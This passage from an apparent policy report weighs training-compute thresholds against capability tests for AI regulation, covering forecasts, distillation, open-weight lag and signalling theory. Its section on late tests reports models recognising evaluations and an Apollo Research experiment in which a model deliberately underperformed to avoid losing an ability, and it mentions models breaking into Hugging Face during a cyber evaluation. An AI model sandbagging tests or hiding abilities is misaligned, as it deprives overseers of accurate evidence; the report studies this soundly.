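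Harm also depends on circumstances outside the model. A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders as well as attackers. Its danger depends on how many people want to attack, how able they are, and how well hospitals, banks and governments can withstand attacks. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected the quantities, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

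Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a paper for policymakers that draws on Hooker's essay, objects specifically to this link. It argues that doctors use a threshold for low birth weight because good evidence ties birth weight directly to the risk of harm, whereas no such evidence ties training compute to harm from AI. Hooker describes two models that used the same number of operations, only one of which received safety training. Both fall on the same side of any compute threshold, although the one with safety training poses much less risk. Cohere has a commercial interest because the rules it criticises could apply to its own models, but it describes the evidence fairly.

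The example is a good argument against restricting both models because of their compute alone. An authority still has reason to ask both developers for information, because it cannot know which model had the safety training until somebody tells it. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove its safety training with further training.

Some harms have little to do with the thresholds. Hooker notes that larger models produce more toxic text and leak more private training data, but that these effects appear in models far below 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler agree, and would apply rules on privacy, copyright and discrimination regardless of compute. Transformer limits its defence of thresholds to "anticipated risks", such as help for an amateur who wants to build a biological weapon. When the article appeared in 2024, it was reasonable to assume that existing models offered little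 more help with such questions than a web search. The companies' own determinations in 2025 and 2026 have made that assumption outdated for the leading models.

### Early figures and outside checks

At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, renting the chips for 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. Because large training runs are so expensive, developers plan them carefully and know roughly how many operations they will use before they start. They can therefore protect the model's weights from theft during training, instead of waiting to find out what the model can do. An outsider can check the total number of operations afterwards without seeing the developer's data or methods.

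These objections concern which compute to count. A distilled student model may need little compute because its developer has already used a great deal to train the teacher. Epoch cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Most rules count only the student's training, and they also leave out reward models, the separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. Generating synthetic data with another model can also take substantial compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget.

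Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that the exact method of counting compute was not critical, since the compute of leading models was growing so quickly. This reasoning works well for synthetic data, where a 25 per cent error changes the classification of very few models, but poorly for distillation, where a student model could be nearly as capable as its teacher with an official count thirty times lower.

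Hooker also worries about training spread across many computers with different owners, where nobody may be able to count all the operations. Transformer considers secret training unlikely because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model while lying to the government about it. This argument is convincing for companies with investors, employees and cloud contracts, but it offers little assurance about a government that trains models in its own data centres.

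### Other candidates for a first filter

The claim that no other measure would do as well as training compute is easier to defend. Heim and Koessler compare it with ten alternatives. Parameters are easy to count, but developers can change their number greatly without changing what the model can do, for example by removing redundant ones after training. The quantity of training data can also be counted, but its quality matters at least as much and has no agreed measure. The number of users indicates how many people an accident could affect, but it is known only after release and is irrelevant if somebody steals the model before then. An estimate of the risk itself would be ideal, but for a new technology with little history of accidents, it has to rely on expert judgement about scenarios that may leave out the important ones.

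Effective compute, an alternative measure, is the amount of training compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the methods of some earlier date. If a model performs as well as one that would have taken 10^26 operations with 2023 methods, its effective compute is 10^26 operations in 2023 terms, however much compute its developer actually used. This would correct for better methods, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. But the result depends on which performance test is chosen. Heim and Koessler recommend that companies use the measure internally but that regulators not use it yet.

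Hooker prefers an index of several measures, including tests for the specific dangers governments fear. Transformer replies that abandoning compute would mean running expensive tests on thousands of models, nearly all of them harmless, and that small companies could least afford it. That objection holds for tests that need teams of experts. Automated question sets are cheap enough to run on almost any model, but they are the easiest tests for a developer to manipulate.

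### Small scientific models and GPT-5

Specialised scientific models are a hard case for compute thresholds because they need so little computation. MegaSyn is a program that designs molecules for new drugs and normally avoids toxic ones. When researchers reversed that preference, it proposed tens of thousands of toxic molecules in under six hours. They included known chemical weapons and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, also used a minimal amount of compute by comparison with leading language models. A general threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations has a hit rate of practically zero for models like these. (Designing a molecule is still a long way from producing it, so the danger depends on the user's laboratory skills as well.)

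The 2023 US executive order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences to address this problem. Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM, a model of protein sequences, exceeded this threshold about sixfold and that many others came within a factor of ten. None of them seemed clearly more dangerous than earlier models, so the lower threshold produced false alarms and no evident hits. A developer could also avoid it by keeping biological data just under half of the total, and would then face only the general threshold. Galactica, a language model trained on scientific material, has some ability with biological sequences but would probably not have counted as a biological model.

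Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology. Researchers have not established scaling laws for the specialised tools, whose performance depends heavily on the quality of their data, so the first step of the argument, from compute to capability, already fails for these models. The tools also need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so a threshold low enough to include them would apply to many laboratories.

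GPT-5 is a more troubling case, because it is a general model of exactly the kind that the thresholds are meant for. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch's researchers think GPT-5 used less training compute, because OpenAI put its effort into reasoning training on a smaller base model instead of another very large pre-training run. Yet GPT-5 was clearly more capable. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4.5 scored about 71 per cent on GPQA and GPT-5 about 86. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 a medium risk for biological and chemical weapons, but treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High. (The company had revised its risk levels in between, so the two ratings are not exactly comparable.)

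If Epoch is right, any threshold set between the two models' training compute would have included the weaker model and excluded the stronger one. This would contradict Transformer's claim that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. It would also show the limits of the reply about ranking, since OpenAI divided its compute differently between the two models.

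The case weakens existing law less. Both models are probably above the European threshold of 10^25, and a company that trains models of this size is likely to have at least one above 10^26, which makes it a frontier developer under the state laws. Epoch also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs for GPT-6, and predicted in an article with Google DeepMind's writers that new capabilities will probably continue to appear among the developers who spend the most on compute. The case suggests that compute is more useful for identifying the developers who might build a dangerous model than for ranking the models they build.

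### How OpenAI and Anthropic determine capability levels

A capability threshold applies when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, however much compute its developer used. The most detailed thresholds are in AI companies' own safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels each for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it could open up new routes to such harm.

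In biology, a model is rated High if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. The Critical level includes models that can enable an expert to develop a dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate either complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the work of finding and using important software flaws. To be Critical, it must be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

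OpenAI uses several kinds of evidence, not a single score, to decide a model's level. It starts with automated tests and follows them with closer examinations, which can include attacks by outside experts and trials with human participants. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

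Anthropic's policy separates known chemical and biological weapons from novel ones. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help groups with more expertise create novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic, too, combines tests with expert judgement and publishes its reasoning in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model.

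The main determinations of 2026 were these:

| Model | Level | Determination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Anthropic, CB-2 | Not reached |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Reached, the first model at this level |

The classification of Mythos 5 depended heavily on Anthropic's own judgement. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) concludes that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it does not meet the definition of CB-2. The distinction depends on how much help the model gives and how novel and destructive the resulting weapon would be, and reasonable experts could disagree about both.

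### Precautionary determinations

Companies had placed models at a level without firm proof before GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI applied the High safeguards to GPT-5 although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

The definitions make firm proof almost impossible because they refer to what a novice or a team of experts could achieve in the real world, and nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build and release a pathogen. Developers therefore test substitutes for the real task. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored about 25 per cent on average, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored about 63 per cent. The margins of error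 were wide, and a written plan leaves out the laboratory work, where many attempts would fail. The result is too high to dismiss, but it doesn't prove that the model would enable an attack.

Proving that a model lacks an ability is even harder. A tester who fails to get dangerous help from a model may just have asked the wrong way. Once the easy tests no longer provide reassurance, a cautious company treats the capability threshold as crossed. A precautionary High rating is therefore weaker evidence of danger than one based on a demonstrated ability. Published summaries do not always make clear which kind of rating a model received.

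### Late tests and hidden abilities

Developers cannot test a model's capabilities until partway through training. Forecasts based on smaller models have been unreliable, and Heim and Koessler note that forecasters disagree widely. OpenAI's framework calls for Critical safeguards during development, but much of Astra's development was over by the time the company concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached that level. OpenAI confirmed it on 1 September and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later.

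Testing can itself be dangerous. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's models were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at the time of the Hugging Face break-in.

Tests can also understate what a model will eventually do. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the answers greatly. Users may later find better prompts, add tools or train the model further. If these changes improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would, a test of the original model could be badly out of date within months. Heim and Koessler therefore want developers to make such improvements before testing. Other errors make models look better than they are. A test whose questions were in the training data measures memory as much as ability, and since several tests usually exist for the same skill, a developer can choose the one on which its model scores best.

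A model may also recognise that it is being tested, a difficulty that does not arise when counting operations. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of test material and real conversations and asked which was which. Given one example of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model voiced a suspicion of being tested in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. That figure excludes any suspicions the model did not voice.

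A model that recognises a test may not do its best. In 2024, Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test together with a document stating that a score above 50 per cent would lead the developers to remove its arithmetic ability. The model's accuracy fell from 99 to 34 per cent. The set-up was contrived, and a drop in arithmetic is easy to notice. In a test of laboratory knowledge, where nobody knows beforehand what the model should score, a similar drop could be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Developers can make it harder for a model to hide its ability by training it directly on the tested task, though this adds to the cost. A developer that wants to avoid regulation could also train its model to fail a known test.

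### Compute and capability tests compared

The table compares training compute and capability tests with the other measures a regulator might use. It largely follows a ranking Heim and Koessler offer as a first attempt.

| Measure | Closeness to harm | When available | Cost | Checking from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Distant | Estimate before training, total afterwards | Very low | Possible from records of chips and running time |
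| Capability tests | Closer, but blind to who uses the model and how well society can defend itself | During and after training | Low for automated questions, high for expert trials | Requires access to the model and specialist testers |
| Effective compute | As close as the performance test it uses | After training | Moderate, with no agreed method | Requires details of the developer's methods |
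| Number of users | Close for accidents and common misuse, distant for theft | After release | Low | Moderately easy |
| Estimate of risk | Closest in principle | Mostly after training | High | Difficult, because it rests on expert judgement |

A good test of biological knowledge indicates what a model could contribute to an attack much more directly than training compute does. This advantage is easy to exaggerate, because neither measure indicates whether anyone will attempt an attack. Capability tests are still the better basis for rules that restrict a model, since two models trained with equal compute can differ enormously in how much information they can provide about pathogens.

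Compute's clearer advantage over measured capability is timing. An authority that learns of a planned training run has months to prepare, for example by arranging for its own specialists to test the model. Outside testers need the developer's cooperation, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that developers have been reluctant to give them extensive access. Without that access, a government that relies on capability levels depends mostly on what the company chooses to disclose.

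Compute and test scores also mislead for different reasons, which makes each more useful as a check on the other. If a model was trained efficiently, an observer who looks only at compute will underrate it, but its test scores will be unaffected. A model that hides its abilities lowers its test scores but can't change how much compute was used to train it. Suppose a developer uses five times as much compute as for its previous model, with similar methods, and the new model scores worse on a test of dangerous biology. The developer may have removed the relevant training data, or the test may have failed to show what the model can do. An authority that saw this mismatch could ask the developer to explain it.

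## How wider access to training changes the signal

Wider access to training affects a compute threshold differently depending on its cause. When cheaper chips let more ordinary developers cross the threshold, the false-alarm rate rises. When training methods improve or people copy an existing model, dangerous capability becomes available below the threshold, and the hit rate falls. Training across many sites changes neither rate, but it makes a developer's compute figure harder for outsiders to check.

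Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use a simple model to separate the effect of hardware from the effect of methods. A developer turns money into operations, and then turns operations into performance:

operations = f_h(money)

performance = f_a(operations)

The function f_h is hardware price performance, or how many operations a dollar buys. The function f_a is algorithmic efficiency, or how well a model performs when trained with a given number of operations, assuming the developer has enough data. A compute threshold is a limit on the number of operations. Cheaper hardware lowers the price of reaching the threshold, and better algorithms raise the capability of a model trained at it.

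Chips and training methods improve together. Training a program to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, which accounts for a fourfold fall in cost. The computation required for this accuracy halved about every nine months, which accounts for a further fall of about 40-fold. Together these imply a 160-fold fall, close to the actual fall of about 200-fold. Most of the saving came from better methods, which appear in a count of operations only as smaller training runs.

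### More developers above a fixed threshold

Heim and Koessler put the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million in 2024. If price performance keeps doubling every two years, the same run will cost about $35 million in 2026 and less than $18 million in 2028, a small sum for a government or a large company in any industry.

Chips are also plentiful. A developer needs about 32,000 chips to perform 10^26 operations in three months, if each chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 per cent of it. Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 12 million such chips operating at the end of 2025, assuming that new chips take six months to install. One run of that size would have used less than 0.3 per cent of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 per cent of the total, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta had perhaps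 another 15 per cent. At least half of the world's AI computing power was therefore in other uses. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the most detailed forecast of how many models will cross the legal thresholds. Kumar and Manning began with the total computing power used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two annual growth rates. The first, 6.3-fold, is the growth of training compute in Epoch's database from 2017 to 2023. The second, which they gave three times the weight, is another forecaster's projection of 3.4-fold, based on chip production, chip efficiency and the share of chips in use for AI.

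Kumar and Manning assigned 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models according to a pattern that had held since 2017. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest take about 90 per cent of it, and models in the next factor of ten take about 9 per cent. The largest model's share has varied widely, so they drew it at random from between 5 and 50 per cent. They ran the calculation 1,000 times, and the table gives their median forecasts with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

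| Released models above | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 operations | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 operations | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

More models cross a fixed compute threshold each year than the year before. A relative threshold, which moves with the largest training run so far, gives a much steadier count. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run's compute, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 35.

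Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and all 24 observed counts fell inside the 90 per cent intervals. For example, 54 models had exceeded 10^23 operations by the end of 2023 and 4 had exceeded 10^25, and both figures match the method's medians exactly. However, they had fitted the method to data from the same years, which weakens the check. Accurate 90 per cent intervals would normally miss two or three of 24 counts, so these may be too wide.

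Later counts are a better test of Kumar and Manning's forecast. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 operations from 12 developers, including Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco, and could not rule out that another 22 had also passed that level. The list was consistent with the forecast, whose medians imply about 34 models by that date. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more models were likely to pass the European threshold within months. The European Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

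The forecast for 10^26 operations looks less accurate. Epoch listed only two models above that level, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and called the estimate for Opus 4 speculative. Grok 4 followed in July 2025, which would bring the count of known models to three, the very bottom of the forecast interval for the end of that year. In September 2026, Epoch still gave Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. One explanation, from Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, is that the leading companies have put much of their computing power into experiments on training methods. Some companies may also have crossed the threshold without publishing enough for outsiders to notice. When Epoch has to infer a model's compute from its test scores, the estimate is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

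Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar forecast from different assumptions, including how much companies will spend on the largest training run. It projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030 (61 and 528 in the extreme scenarios). A model counts as notable if, for example, it is widely cited, widely used or the best of its kind. Both forecasts rely on the same database, so they don't independently confirm each other.

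Many models have already passed an older threshold of 10^23 operations. Epoch AI found that developers had trained only two models above it by 2020, but at least 324 by May 2025. The European Commission now uses this threshold only as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

The number of models above 10^26 operations can grow without raising the false-alarm rate, because the total number of models is growing too. But Epoch expects the number of notable models released each year to rise by only 18 per cent annually, so the share above 10^26 must increase steeply if its forecast is right. Whether the additional models are false alarms depends on what counts as dangerous. Because training methods are improving, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same number in 2024. Some of these later models may be dangerous by today's standards,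 and they would raise the base rate of dangerous models instead of the false-alarm rate.

### Dangerous capability with less compute

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. The range is wide partly because researchers measure different things. Estimates of about 3-fold and 6-fold describe how training methods improve in general. Those from 16-fold to 60-fold describe catch-up, which is how quickly the requirement falls for later developers once a leader has reached the capability. Later developers know that the capability is achievable, and they can learn from the leader's published methods, its model's answers and its former employees.

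If the required compute falls g-fold each year, the number of years until it has fallen by a factor F is

years = log F ÷ log g

At a rate of 3-fold a year, a tenfold fall from 10^26 operations to 10^25 (F = 10) takes log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years. The table also gives the times for a capability that first appears in a training run as large as Grok 4's.

| Yearly fall in required compute | From 10^26 to 10^25 | From 5 × 10^26 to 10^26 | From 5 × 10^26 to 10^25 |
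|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 11 months | 2.2 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 7 months | 17 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months | 11 months |

At the slowest of these rates, lawmakers could keep up by revising a threshold every year or two. At the fastest, the compute needed for a new capability could fall below the American threshold before a legislature held its first hearing on that capability. The catch-up rates seem more relevant for predicting when other developers will be able to build a dangerous model. However, they come from general tests of ability, and progress could be slower in fields such as biology, where good data are scarce.

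DeepSeek-V3 is an example of rapid catch-up. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 scored within about ten percentage points of GPT-4o on a combined index of tests. Epoch's estimates suggest that it took about a twelfth as much compute to train, although Epoch had to infer GPT-4o's figure from test scores. The study uses DeepSeek-V3 as its example of what Brazil or Mexico could train, with about 3 × 10^24 operations. Either country could then have a model close to the best of 2024 without reaching even the European threshold.

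Secrecy slows the spread of better methods. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. When a company keeps its methods secret, other companies can learn them only from leaks, from employees who change jobs, or by making the same discoveries themselves.

Better methods lower the hit rate when some developers settle for the older capability and stop below the threshold. The drop is not automatic, because a developer who could build a dangerous model with less compute may still use more to get a better one. *Hyperdimensional's Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 essay, points out that this creates a dilemma for lawmakers. If they leave the threshold where it is, falling prices will push more and more small companies over it, but if they raise it to spare those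 companies, more of the models that match today's best will fall below it.

### Distillation and copied models

A distilled student model learns from its teacher's answers and avoids most of the training the teacher needed. At DistilBERT's ratio of about 3 per cent, a student of a model trained with 10^26 operations would need about 3 × 10^24, less than a third of the European threshold. DistilBERT was a small, early model, so this figure is only illustrative.

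Better training methods can produce a dangerous model below the threshold even though no related model ever crossed it. A distilled model, by contrast, is always trained on the outputs of an existing "teacher" model. If the teacher crossed the threshold, its developer may already have notified an authority, which can expect weaker copies to follow but will not know who is making them or how many there will be.

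A developer can also continue training a model that someone else built. *Thomson* (2026) describes further training of frontier models for countries that want AI under their own control. The largest version took about 4.6 × 10^23 operations, less than a twentieth of the European threshold. Its developers conclude that the stricter European duties do not apply to it. The state laws also appear to count only a company's own computation.

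Anyone who downloads an open-weight model needs no training compute. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard disk. Someone who steals a closed model's weights also needs no training compute, and Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and large terrorist groups among those who might try.

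How downloads affect the threshold's hit rate depends on whether the observer is counting models or people. A thousand copies of a model still count as one model, which may well have crossed the threshold when its developer trained it. But if the observer is looking for everyone who has a dangerous capability, the threshold misses each person who downloads a copy.

### How far open models lag behind

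Several organisations have measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly from about three months in October 2025.

Estimates of the lag are a little longer in cybersecurity. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published its first analysis of the lag in the summer of 2026. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten. In October, Epoch found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber capability. The two organisations use different tests, so their figures do not show whether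 the gap is still closing. All the estimates are well under a year, but they may be too short because developers can train their models to do well on public tests.

Open models can trail the leading models in time and still exceed compute thresholds. Some, such as Llama 3.1 405B, were trained with more than 10^25 operations, so their developers may have to report even though the people who download them do not.

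GLM-5.3 has serious offensive cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that it turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. If GLM-5.3 is six or seven months behind closed models, it is about level with those of early 2026, when OpenAI first treated one of its own models as High in cybersecurity.

So far there is little sign that such abilities have increased harm to the public. Polls by Epoch and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, though such polls would probably not reveal a rise in attacks on companies or governments. Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier version, to help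 defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

### When anyone can download the same capability

Suppose a new closed model reaches a capability threshold for cyberattacks, but anyone can already download a model with the same ability. The test result is still good evidence of what the new model can do, but much weaker evidence that attackers can do something they could not do before.

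The difference affects what an authority should do with the result. In the earlier example, restricting a dangerous model cost 40 units and prevented 100 units of harm. If four out of five attackers would use the downloadable model instead, the restriction would prevent only 20 units of harm. It would cost more than it saved even if the authority were certain the new model was dangerous, though a report costing 1 unit could still be worthwhile.

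This reasoning applies only if the downloadable model is a real substitute for the closed one. A level such as OpenAI's High covers a wide range of ability, so two models can both be above a capability threshold even though one is far better. A closed model that a company runs for its customers may also be easier to use, and the company may have enough chips to serve far more attackers at once than could run the downloadable model themselves.

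A capability threshold is most useful just before a developer releases the first downloadable model with a dangerous ability. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible", because nobody can recall the copies. An authority that learns of the ability after the release has lost its best opportunity to act. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but does not yet cover open ones. It therefore leaves out the releases for which early notice matters most.

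### Training across many sites

Large developers have good reasons to train one model in several data centres. In Hyperdimensional's example, a company that needs ten gigawatts of electricity could more easily find two gigawatts in each of five places. Universities and start-ups could combine chips that none could afford alone. But the chips must keep exchanging updates to the model's weights during training, which becomes slower and less reliable over long distances.

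Spreading a training run across several data centres does not reduce the number of operations, so a law that counts them still applies. But it makes a developer's figure harder for outsiders to check, because each data centre's records would cover only part of the run and somebody would have to know which parts belonged together. A developer could use these gaps to evade a reporting rule. Clusters of ordinary computers caused a related problem for the export controls of the 1990s.

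Developers with something to hide would account for most of the missing reports, so the reports' hit rate would fall while their false-alarm rate stayed about the same. A regulator could require the owners of smaller clusters to register, but Barnett warns that this makes monitoring harder and more intrusive.

For now, large training runs are hard to hide because most AI chips are in a few very large data centres. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. But if the total was 12 million chips, the other 29 per cent could still have carried out about a hundred three-month runs of 10^26 operations at once. Some chips are also missing from official records. Epoch found that trade data were consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips into China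 through Malaysia.

### Why the largest investors still give early warning

Pilz and colleagues make the best argument that a threshold can remain useful as training spreads. They distinguish two effects of falling costs. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect). Better methods and cheaper chips therefore help the largest investors as well as everyone else.

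One illustration follows a new capability across three kinds of developer: the company that spends the most, a medium-sized company and an individual. At first nobody can build a model with the capability. As costs fall, the largest company reaches it first, then the medium-sized company, and finally the individual. By then the largest company has much more capable models and may have found further capabilities that nobody else can yet reproduce. In reality, the largest investors have also increased their spending faster than others, which widens their lead.

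A threshold near the frontier could therefore still help identify models with new dangerous abilities after it had stopped distinguishing those with older ones. Suppose developers release 100 notable models in a year, and 15 of them are within a factor of ten of the largest training run, as in Kumar and Manning's median forecast. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the first model with a new dangerous ability is among those 15, a threshold that covers them has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 14 per cent, giving a likelihood ratio between 5 and 6.

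If 50 of the 100 models have an older ability, including all 15 near the frontier, only 30 per cent of the models with that ability are above the threshold. Of the 85 models below it, 35 (41 per cent) have the ability, compared with 50 per cent of all models. Knowing that a model is below the threshold therefore gives little reassurance about the older ability, even though the threshold still works reasonably well for the new one. The threshold would have to move to stay near the frontier, as a relative threshold does.

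The assumption that new abilities appear near the frontier is less secure than it was in 2023. Pilz and colleagues reason about how much a company invests, whereas the legal thresholds count the operations used to train one model. OpenAI was still one of the largest investors when it trained GPT-5, but Epoch thinks it used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Transformer notes that Grok 4 was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, even though its developer had pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model. If companies use their computing power for experiments instead of one enormous run, the first model with a dangerous ability could come from a leading company and still use far less training compute than the largest run.

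Pilz and colleagues also describe situations in which the leaders lose their advantage. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on them achieves almost nothing, and smaller developers have caught up. A dangerous ability could reach a similar ceiling. Some dangers may also first appear in small scientific models such as AlphaFold, which was trained with about 10^20 operations, a millionth of the American threshold. A leading company may also release a model before discovering everything the model can do.

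Even when the warning comes from the right company, governments have limited time to use it. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can find and repair weaknesses. In cybersecurity, the lag is currently four to seven months. California's large developers normally send the state their confidential summaries of catastrophic risk only every three months, so a summary could arrive when half of that time has gone. Defenders may have longer if a company holds a model back for several months before releasing it and tells them about it.

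More time may not help much in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin someone designed with a weaker one. In that case, an early warning would be useful mainly for preventing the model's weights from spreading.

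## Whether crossing a threshold shows intent

An authority that learns early of a dangerous ability still does not know what the developer means to do with it. Capability is what a developer can already do, such as running a model that breaks into well-defended computers. Latency is the capacity to build a weapon quickly without having decided to build one. A company has latency if its chips and engineers could turn its programming assistant into an attack tool within weeks, whether or not anyone there has thought of doing so. Intent is the decision to build the weapon, and it can change in an afternoon without any change in the company's training compute.

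### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis studied how governments judge each other's plans when all of them have reasons to lie. Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis* (2000) that Jervis's first book distinguished signals from indices. A signal in this sense is something an actor can easily say or do whether or not it is true, such as a minister's assurance that a new data centre will serve hospitals. An index is evidence that is too hard to fake, or too much a part of the actor to disguise. Scholars now usually speak of "cheap talk" and "costly signals" instead.

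Performing 10^26 operations takes a great many chips and a lot of electricity, so a training run of that size shows that the developer has substantial resources, but it does not show what the developer plans to do.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when a costly action separates one kind of actor from another. (Spence borrowed the terms "indices" and "signals" from Jervis but changed their meaning. His indices are traits nobody can alter, such as age, and his signals are traits people can alter at a cost, such as education.) In his example, some workers produce 1 unit and others produce 2, and an employer cannot tell them apart. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and a wage of 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers, who perhaps find studying easier, only ½.

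The higher wage is worth 1 extra to everybody. The less productive workers do without education if y* is more than 1, and the others acquire it if y*/2 is less than 1. The two groups therefore separate perfectly when

1 < y* < 2

If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied this reasoning to leaders who want to prove that they will fight. They can sink costs by paying upfront for something expensive, such as mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands, for example by making a public threat, so that voters will punish them for backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues against this that mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands, because it costs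 money and makes victory more likely, and that leaders can then bluff.

After a training run, the developer has spent the money but owns a valuable model. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) uses the term "reducible costs" for money that an actor pays at once but can recover later by carrying out a threat or promise. The chance to recover the money makes the threat or promise more believable. Most AI companies hope to recover their training costs from subscribers and business customers, so by the same logic, their spending makes it more believable that they plan to sell a product.

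### The condition for separating hostile from civilian developers

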